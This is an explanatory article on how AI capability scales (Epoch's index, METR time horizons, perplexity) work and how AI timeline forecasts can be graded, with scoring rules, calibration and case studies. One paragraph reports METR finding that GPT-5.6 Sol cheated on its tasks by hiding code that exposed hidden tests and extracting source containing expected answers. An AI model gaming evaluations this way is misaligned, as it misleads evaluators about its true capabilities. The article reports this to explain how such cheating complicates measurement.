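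Benchmarks that models have in common link their results on one scale. If an old model was tested on benchmarks A and B and a new one on B and C, the two can be compared through B. C can then be given a difficulty on the same scale as A, even if A stopped being informative years ago. The index can therefore keep rising after models reach the top score on individual benchmarks, as long as people keep writing harder ones.

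The scale's unit and zero are conventions. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models. In September 2026, Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167.

A gain of 15 points, about what the leading models have gained per year since 2024, is thus three quarters of the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. In theory it is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, because Epoch AI designed the scale to be linear. It doesn't mean that a model is 15% more capable, because the values assigned to the two reference models are arbitrary. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50, GPT-5 would have had 67% more points than Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of 15% more. The gain is also unrelated to the 15 points in a standard deviation of IQ.

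ECI points can be converted into odds for only one benchmark at a time. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 138.8 and solves 8% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142.0 and solves 19%. The 3.2-point difference therefore corresponds to odds of success 2.7 times as high. At that rate, 15 points would multiply the odds by about 110, and 29 points would multiply them by 10,000. Two models are far too few to establish a slope, so these numbers are only an illustration. Epoch AI plots a separate curve for each benchmark, and because some are steeper or shallower, the same 29 points would multiply the odds by a different amount on other benchmarks.

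The index extends past human level but doesn't mark where that level is. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds it by placing several tiers of people on the same scale as the models, but calls the result arguably quite objectionable. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. The paper instead proposes a model with four separate skills. A machine could then be far above people in one skill and below them in another, which brings back the problem of how to weight the skills.

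Rates of progress are easier to interpret than scores because a gain of zero means no progress, so a ratio of two gains is meaningful even where a ratio of two scores isn't. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index.

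So we can say "twice as fast" here, but not "twice as smart". Even "twice as fast" depends on the steps being equal, and on the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that the speed-up it found in several measures may not extend to tasks where correctness is hard to verify, since companies can train models more easily on tasks with checkable answers. METR concluded that AI had caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

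### Time horizons

METR's own scale is the one that people extrapolate most often, because its unit is familiar. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average. The length of a task is normally the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
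2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and software marks the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

Because the curve uses the logarithm of the length, one can write it as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

where k is the steepness. If the task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is 1 and the chance is one half.

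The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works, since agents are usually several times faster on tasks they can do. An agent's chance of success also isn't 50% on every task of that length. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third.

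The time-horizon scale has a true zero, so one horizon can be 10,000 times as long as another. The scale doesn't stop at human level, but it is limited in practice because people have to time the tasks or estimate how long they take. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

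A 12-hour horizon is 1,440 times GPT-3.5's 30 seconds. If a later model reaches 83 hours, its horizon will be about 10,000 times GPT-3.5's. Few people would take that to mean it was 10,000 times smarter than GPT-3.5. The ratio also wouldn't show how many times smarter the model was than a person, because METR's data has no horizon for people.

### Thirteen more doublings

A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. More recent estimates are mostly near four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The table starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and assumes a constant doubling time.

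| Doubling time | Time for a factor of 10,000 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 39 months | May 2029 |
| 4 months | 53 months | July 2030 |
| 7 months | 93 months | November 2033 |

The choice of doubling time alone moves the date by four and a half years. The fastest rate also depends on which tasks METR uses. With the older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, a difference of 20 days that adds up to almost nine months over 13.3 doublings.

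A worse problem is that nobody could complete the task at the end of the extrapolation alone within a normal career. Ten thousand times 12 hours is 120,000 hours, or 60 years of full-time work, so METR would have no human time to compare with the machine's. It could use a team's combined hours, but that total depends on how well the team divides the work. METR also doesn't count a job as long if people can simply split it up, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

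METR's measurements become unreliable far earlier than that. In May 2026 it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Opus 4.6 was already difficult to measure at 12 hours. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 66 hours, because it solved some of the hardest tasks and few remained that could show an upper limit. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because there are far fewer very long tasks than short ones and the estimates of how long they take humans are more often guesses.

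Cheating also complicated METR's (2026) measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in June. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed part of the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon is higher if METR counts such runs as successes than if it counts them as failures. METR reported that the measurement depended heavily on this choice and on how much of the cheating it had detected.

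The trend up to now is more solid than these individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too long or too short by the typical difference between two people, but this would leave the growth rate unchanged because every horizon would shift by the same factor. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the growth rate.

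Doublings of human time also aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, without assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early doublings were easy, and nobody has the data to tell how hard the next 13 will be.

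On 20 November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The human times for the longer tasks are estimates, so these tasks extend the scale but make its upper end less certain.

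### Horizons on real work

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and biased. Data from real work allows a partial check. In November 2026, *Research acceleration* estimated how often OpenAI's agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own.

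| Human time needed | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of about two hours, far below the 12 hours that METR gave Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. Part of the gap comes from how the tasks are timed, because the professionals METR times start without knowing the project and need longer than someone who works on it every day. Another part comes from how the results are graded. METR found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when software runs a test.

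Ramez Naam, a technology writer, uses this data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, and that OpenAI's real horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

His conclusion depends a lot on using the 80% horizon. Fitting METR's curve to the table above, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Both results come from the same four numbers, and three of the four horizons lie well outside the lengths that OpenAI reported, so neither growth rate deserves much confidence. But the pattern is plausible, because agents became much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short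 ones, which flattens the curve.

The two meanings of "10,000 times", as a multiple of the horizon or of the odds of success, also diverge when the curve is flatter. In METR's formula, making the horizon 10,000 times as long multiplies the odds of success on any given task by 10,000^k. OpenAI's March figures give a k of almost exactly 1, so the odds would also be about 10,000 times as high. With October's k of about 0.66, they would be about 440 times as high.

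### Predicting text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as another scale for comparing companies' models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of a word) as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is zero for a model that always assigns 100% probability to the correct next token.

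The log-perplexity scale extends past human level, and language models were already better than people at guessing the next token by 2022. But the scale has a floor, because even a perfect predictor can't know what a stranger will type next. If that unavoidable uncertainty is 1% of today's models' log-perplexity, no future model can reduce log-perplexity more than a hundredfold from today's level.

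Perplexity also misses much of what makes models useful. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports the proposal but points out that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and that scores depend on how a company splits text into tokens. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period, METR's time horizon estimate rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours, a factor of 90.

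## How can the accuracy of an AI timeline forecast be scored?

Some AI predictions are easy to check. If someone had forecast in 2025 that a model would reach a 12-hour time horizon on METR's tasks by February 2026, a grader could look up the number. Executives' predictions are seldom this easy to check, because they contain words such as "AGI" and "probably", they are made in interviews years apart, and nobody agreed beforehand what would count as coming true. A grader can still score many of them, but has to make several choices, ideally before looking at the outcomes.

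### A grading procedure

Suppose a chief executive said in January 2024 that a novel written by AI would reach a national bestseller list by the end of 2025. (This example, like the others below unless they name a source, is invented.) To grade this speaker, one would:

1. Collect every dated prediction the speaker has made, including those that came true. It helps to choose the places to search, such as all earnings calls and all long interviews, before reading any of them.
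2. Copy the exact words and note the day the speaker said them.
3. Write a resolution criterion, which is the rule that decides whether the forecast came true.
4. Have at least two graders apply the criterion independently.
5. Compare the speaker's score with that of a simple baseline.
6. List the forecasts that are still pending, and those that nobody could grade.

The forecasting platform Metaculus keeps pages of predictions by public figures, so it has rules for the second step. It accepts only the person's own statements, not those of a spokesperson or employee, and it prefers the original source to news stories that repeat it. News stories can introduce mistakes, such as Fortune's tenfold error about Son's Barcelona speech.

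The third step is the hardest. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the political psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied expert forecasts since the 1980s. The test is whether a clairvoyant, given the question, could say definitively whether the criterion will be met. A clairvoyant couldn't do this for the novel without knowing which list counts, how much a human editor may rewrite, and what happens if the author hides the use of AI. The guidelines also call for a fallback in case the data source stops publishing.

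A forecasting platform writes its criteria before anyone forecasts, but someone grading an old interview writes them afterwards and may be tempted to word them to give the verdict they expect. One safeguard is to state what would change the verdict, as *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* does for each of its verdicts on a well-known 2024 essay about AI progress.

Graders can disagree even when the criterion is detailed. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, two people grading AI researchers' predictions initially disagreed about whether AI could already "write good Python code", although the survey had specified what the system would be given. A report should therefore include how often the graders agreed and how often they would have agreed by chance. Two graders who each mark 80% of the statements as misses at random will agree on 68% of them on average (0.8 × 0.8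 + 0.2 × 0.2).

### Scoring a probability

The simplest score is a count of hits and misses. But it treats a forecast of 51% exactly like one of 99%, since both are on the "yes" side of the line, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out. Two better scores use the probability itself. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is

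Brier score = (p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is

log score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Lower is better for both.

| Forecast | Brier, event doesn't happen | Log, event doesn't happen | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
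| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

If the chief executive gave the novel a 70% chance and no such novel appeared, the forecast's Brier score is 0.49, where lower is better. A baseline that gives every bold AI prediction a 10% chance scores 0.01. One result can't show how much better the baseline is, because if a single novel had sold well, the chief executive would have scored 0.09 and the baseline 0.81. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says that scores on individual questions aren't very informative, and that only totals over many questions are.

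Published scores also follow different conventions. GJ Open, a platform that grew out of Tetlock's research, adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. A 70% forecast that comes true therefore scores 0.18 instead of 0.09, and the worst possible score is 2. Metaculus leaves out the minus sign in the log score, so higher is better.

Why square the error, when one could just subtract? Metaculus gives the example of predicting whether a fair die will land on six. The true chance is about 17%, but under plain subtraction a forecaster gets a better average score by claiming 5%. Squaring removes this reward for exaggeration. If the true chance is q, the average Brier score is

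(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is luck, which no forecaster can avoid. The first is zero only when the forecaster states the true chance. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper, and the log score has it too. A proper rule matters to the grader even when the forecaster is an executive giving an interview, who isn't trying to minimise a Brier score, because under an improper rule a habitual exaggerator could outrank someone who gave honest probabilities.

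Two proper rules can still disagree about who did better. Suppose three events all fail to happen. Anna had given them 99.9%, 1% and 1%, and Ben had given each of them 70%. Lower is better on both the Brier score and the log score used here. Anna wins on the average Brier score, 0.33 to 0.49, but Ben wins on the average log score, 1.20 to 2.31, because the log score penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more severely. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that such disagreements between imperfect forecasters can persist even with unlimited data. The grader should therefore pick a rule before seeing the results, or publish the scores under both. If an executive's flat statement that something "will" happen is scored as 100%, one miss makes their average log score infinite. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only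 probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

The baseline matters as much as the scoring rule. Metaculus compares forecasters either with a flat 50% or with one another, and GJ Open compares them with the crowd's median score. A flat 50% is too easy to beat if the statements are mostly dramatic claims with short deadlines, because doubting all of them is enough. A better baseline is the success rate of similar earlier predictions, fixed before the grading starts. Even a crude baseline can be hard to beat. Collins stresses in his review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that simple algorithms did better than the experts in Tetlock's study, which ran for almost 20 years.

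### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, those they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and so on. Philip Tetlock found that events his experts were 90% confident about happened more like 70% of the time, as he said in the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

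A handful of forecasts is too few to reveal an error of that size. Suppose a speaker makes five independent forecasts at 90% and four come true. A perfectly calibrated speaker would get exactly four right 33% of the time, and one whose "90%" really means 70% would do so 36% of the time, so the result barely helps to tell them apart.

With 20 such forecasts, a grader could take 15 or fewer hits as a sign of overconfidence. The grader would then wrongly label a calibrated speaker overconfident about 4% of the time and correctly identify the overconfident one about 76% of the time. But few executives have made 20 independent forecasts with a stated probability, let alone 20 with the same probability. Almost no forecasts about AGI itself have been resolved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists this lack of resolved forecasts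 among the field's main weaknesses. Graders can check calibration on nearer events, such as benchmark scores, but someone who predicts benchmarks well may still be badly wrong about AGI.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If one bold AI prediction in ten comes true, a forecaster who gives each one a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.09. To do better, the forecaster has to give higher probabilities to the predictions that come true than to the rest.

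### Scoring a date

Many timeline forecasts predict when an event will happen rather than whether it will. A grader can turn such a forecast into a series of yes-or-no forecasts by asking, for each possible deadline, how likely the forecaster thought the event was to happen by then. The grader then calculates a Brier score for each deadline and adds up the scores. With yearly deadlines, the result is the ranked probability score, whose formula appears in *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022). With every possible moment as a deadline, the result is the continuous ranked probability score.

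Suppose an event happens in 2029. The table shows two people's earlier forecasts.

| Deadline (end of year) | Carla's probability | David's probability | Happened by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 2028 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 2029 | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| 2030 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Carla: 0.2² + 0.7² + 0.1² + 0² = 0.54

David: 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.1² + 0² = 0.75

Both gave 2029 a 20% chance, so their log scores are equal. Carla gets the better ranked score because she put more probability on 2028, only a year off. The usual Brier score on GJ Open gives no credit for near misses, so GJ Open uses a special rule for date ranges.

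Gneiting explains in a slide deck that the continuous score for a forecast of a single date is the size of the error. The yearly version works the same way. Someone who had said only "2027" would have 100% in every row and a score of 2, for being two years off. Someone who had said "2028" would score 1. Both do worse than Carla and David, whose forecasts expressed uncertainty.

A weakness of the ranked score is that it favours outcomes near the median of a forecast, however little probability the forecaster gave them. A forecaster might expect AGI in 2027 if current methods work (49%) and in 2031 if they don't (49%), and give 2029 only 2%. If AGI arrives in 2027, the ranked score is 1.00. If it arrives in 2029, the median of the forecast, the score is 0.96, which is slightly better even though the forecaster had nearly ruled that year out. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) therefore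 recommends always including the log score, which here would be 0.71 for 2027 and 3.91 for 2029.

If the event never happens, the sum over deadlines would grow forever, so the grader has to choose a last year and let forecasters put some probability beyond it.

The wording of the interviewer's question also matters. AI Impacts (2017) found modest evidence that people give later forecasts when asked how likely an event is by a certain year than when asked for the year by which it reaches a certain probability. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing effects of this kind can move AI estimates by 10 to 15 years, so two executives whose dates are five years apart may have much the same beliefs.

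### Statements that nobody made for grading

Executives rarely give a probability and instead say "probably" or "my guess is", so a grader has to guess the number they meant. For a single prediction, any number above the baseline's 10% will beat the baseline if the event happens and lose to it if the event doesn't, so the choice of number affects only the margin. Over several predictions, it can change which one wins. If one prediction in five comes true, a speaker who meant 60% each time has a total Brier score of 1.60, against 0.85 for the baseline, while a speaker who meant 25% scores 0.81 and narrowly beats it. A grader should therefore try several values and report whether the verdict changes. Someone who said only that an event "might" happen shouldn't be graded as if they had said "will".

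Undefined terms are a worse problem. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The targets sound alike, yet the dates are 69 years apart. If the speaker defined AGI, the grader should use that definition. If not, the grader can apply the weakest and strictest reasonable definitions, and count the forecast as a miss if it fails on the weakest, a hit if it succeeds on the strictest, and undecided otherwise.

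Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question isn't. It scores neither. That is fair to forecasters on a platform, who didn't write the question. But an executive chooses the wording of their own prediction, and could avoid ever being marked wrong by never saying anything definite, so the report should include the share of statements that nobody could grade.

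Some dated statements are goals, which should be listed separately from forecasts because people often set goals that they expect to miss. "We aim to ship a million robots by 2027" is a goal, but an executive who tells investors that the company will ship a million robots by 2027 is making a forecast.

Scoring a repeated forecast each time it is made can make one error look like many. Suppose an executive gives the same event a 70% chance in ten interviews, and it doesn't happen. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that adding log scores amounts to multiplying probabilities, which is valid only for independent events. Adding the scores from all ten interviews would treat the executive as having given this outcome a chance of 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, instead of 30%.

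Metaculus and GJ Open handle repeated predictions by letting a forecast stand until the forecaster changes it and averaging the score over time. Saying the same thing ten times then counts no more than saying it once. If the executive lowers the 70% to 30% halfway through and the event doesn't happen, the average Brier score is (0.49 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.29. GJ Open also doesn't let people delete forecasts, to stop them from withdrawing when they expect a bad score. Likewise, an executive who stops mentioning a prediction should still be held to it.

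Predictions by the same speaker can depend on each other. If AI progresses faster than expected, forecasts about coding, robots and drug discovery may all come true. Metaculus gives highly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments.

Finally, the event may happen after the deadline. GJ Open doesn't count such events, and other scorers shouldn't either. If the AI novel becomes a bestseller in March 2026, the forecast for the end of 2025 was wrong. But an error of three months is better than one of 30 years, so the delay is worth recording next to the verdict. Dividing the delay by the original forecasting period makes it easier to compare across forecasts. A three-month delay is 12.5% of a two-year forecasting period and 50% of a six-month one.

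### Dates that keep moving

A speaker can avoid ever being wrong by moving the date before it arrives. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects that the heads of technology companies update their predictions so that the breakthrough always stays the same distance away. The slip rate measures this:

slip rate = (new predicted date − old predicted date) ÷ time between the two statements

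If the date stays the same, the slip rate is 0. If the event is always "five years away", it is 1. A negative rate means that the speaker has moved the date closer. Here is an invented record:

| Statement | Predicted date | Slip rate since the previous statement |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | January 2020 | |
| January 2018 | January 2021 | 1 year ÷ 2 years = 0.5 |
| January 2021 | January 2024 | 3 years ÷ 3 years = 1 |

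Over the whole period, the predicted date slipped four years in five, a rate of 0.8. The event was forecast to be four years away at the start and three years away at the end.

The slip rate makes sense only if all the statements are about the same event. A speaker who predicts AGI in one interview and superintelligence in the next hasn't revised a forecast. Statements made close together also distort the rate. If someone says "2027" in October and "2028" in December, the slip rate is 6, although the speaker may just have rounded differently. Statements at least a year apart are safer to use.

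A forecaster can have a slip rate of 1 without acting in bad faith. Suppose somebody believes that a breakthrough has a 20% chance of happening in any given year. The median wait is then about three years, and it stays about three years for as long as the breakthrough hasn't happened. That forecaster should also tell listeners that there is a one-in-five chance of waiting more than seven years. This defence doesn't work for a speaker who always says the breakthrough is the same number of years away and never mentions a range that wide.

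A low slip rate doesn't show that a forecast is accurate. A sceptic who says "2060" every year has a slip rate of 0 but will be 30 years off if the event happens in 2030.

### Deadlines that have not passed

Some AI predictions have deadlines in the 2030s or later, so any grading today is interim. Its results depend on which forecasts it includes.

Suppose ten people predict AGI in 2025, 2027, 2029 and so on up to 2043, and it arrives in 2034. Five of them will have been too early and five too late. But at the end of 2026 only the person who said 2025 has missed a deadline, and by the end of 2033 all five early forecasters have. Until AGI arrives, anyone who counts only passed deadlines will find only forecasts that were too optimistic, even though half the group was too pessimistic.

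Counting only events that have happened causes the opposite error. It can make forecasters look too cautious, because when most predicted dates are distant, the events that come early are the first to be counted. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Dillon looked at 41 questions about when various AI events would occur. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the Metaculus community had predicted. Dillon then checked how likely the community had thought each of the 41 was to have resolved by then. It had given five of them a chance of at least 75%, but only two of those five had resolved, so the community had, if anything, expected too much progress. The sample is tiny, and Dillon notes that one of the other three perhaps should have resolved too.

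The same method works for a speaker who gives probabilities for several years. If someone said in 2024 that AGI had a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and a 60% chance by 2030, the 2025 prediction already has a Brier score of 0.04. We can't yet score a speaker who only said "2030".

Counting forecasts that come true early can also bias a score. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, a question that can resolve "yes" at any time before the deadline but "no" only when 2030 arrives. A grader who records hits as they happen and leaves the rest pending will give every "by 2030" forecaster a perfect record until 2030. It is fairer to pick a cut-off date, score all forecasts with deadlines before it, and list the early hits separately.

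Sceptics' predictions should be scored the same way. "AI won't do this within ten years" has a deadline, and it can be proven wrong sooner. But many sceptics say only that something is "far off", which is too vague to score, as is "soon".

### Lists of misses

The most common fault in popular gradings is choosing statements by how they turned out. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 statements by 30 people, all of them failures. Because it leaves out successful predictions, it can't show how often these people are wrong. Keenable attributes six of the failures to Elon Musk, but that number depends on how many predictions he makes as well as how accurate they are.

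Keenable also observes that only two of the 44 predictions were too pessimistic. This is weak evidence about forecasters, because a search for missed deadlines will mostly find people who expected something too soon. The size of the list also depends on the rules for inclusion. Another version published by Keenable allows one prediction per person and contains 29 statements, 12 of them from the past ten years. The longer version has 21 from the same period.

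Several of Keenable's entries would be rejected under the procedure above. Keenable acknowledges that it graded as misses some corporate goals, a statement that something "might" happen, and a prediction for the "near future". It also graded only the early end of the range in a forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that gave explicit probabilities. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening by an early date, it should fail to happen by then nine times in ten.

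The annual State of AI Report handles selection much better. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades all of them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. A list of only the 23 misses would look much like Keenable's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* avoids selection bias in a similar way, by grading a survey in which everyone answered the same questions, set before the results came in.

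Choosing speakers by their results also biases the assessment. If 1,000 people each pick a year at random from a 20-year range, about 50 will pick the right one, and journalists may well interview those 50 as visionaries. Choosing speakers by a criterion unrelated to their record avoids this bias, for example by including everyone who headed a leading AI company on a particular day.

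## What have gradings of earlier technology forecasts found?

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, so several researchers have been able to check old forecasts against events. Their gradings differ widely, even for the same person. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, judged 86% of his predictions correct, while his harshest grader judged 7% correct.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

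In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had collected. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong converted each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

The predicted dates were often 50 years apart, but about a third of them fell 16 to 25 years after the forecaster made the prediction. These included 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones and from the 15 that had already failed. They had expected experts to do badly, because people develop good judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts human-level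 AI may wait decades to find out. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which is evidence against the popular theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each forecaster arrived at a date, and read "expert authority" to mean that the forecaster was an expert. An expert who gave a reason, such as a trend in hardware, therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil and I. J. Good were in both groups because they relied on their authority for only some of their forecasts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake because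 the data were public.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. The last column of the table comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which removed duplicates and other doubtful entries and kept 65 predictions.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
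| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

So the groups do seem to differ, although they are tiny (the last column includes only six futurists and six "others"). AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because people who think it is close are more likely to work on it. The table can't show which group is more accurate. The 15 failed predictions can't either, because any predicted date that passes before human-level AI arrives counts as a miss.

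Forecasters before and after 2000 expected AI in about the same number of years, so the typical predicted date moved later by roughly a year per year. A single person with that record would have a slip rate near 1. But most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, a short period for judging this pattern.

The most useful result for grading executives may be AI Impacts' comparison of the public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates and the rest roughly agreed, and AI Impacts put the difference at around a decade. People with surprising views are probably keener to publicise them, so a collection of quotations will make a field look more optimistic than it is.

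### Five scores for Kurzweil

Kurzweil's predictions are easier to grade, because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains more than a hundred statements about 2009 and another hundred or so about 2019. Kurzweil (2010) graded the 2009 statements himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) recruited nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, and a separate group did the same on Youtopia, a website where people earn points for voluntary work. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for the 2019 statements with 34 volunteers, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019* reported the results. The programmer Dan Luu (2022) checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*.

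| Grader | Predictions | Right or mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 about 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 about 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

Kurzweil's 86% includes 12 predictions that he calls "essentially correct". These had not come true when he graded them, but he expected them to within a few years, and argues that this is close enough because his book specifies decades. If they are counted as wrong, his score is still 78%.

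Kurzweil and Armstrong also counted differently, finding 147 and 172 predictions in the same text. But if all 127 of Kurzweil's successes stood and the 25 extra predictions were false, he would still have been right 74% of the time, so most of the gap must come from how generously the graders read his words.

Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. A grader who takes "embedded" to mean built into the fabric would mark it false. Kurzweil also marked correct his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, counting cameras and MP3 players as portable computers. This is defensible because he had written about devices that provide many kinds of service, but few people in 2009 would have called a camera a computer.

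The score also depends on whether graders give credit for partly correct predictions. Before recruiting anyone, Armstrong graded ten of the predictions, chosen at random, and found five at least partly true. A reader who graded the same ten counted 10 to 20% as correct, because they required every part of a prediction to be right, while Armstrong accepted ones that were mostly right.

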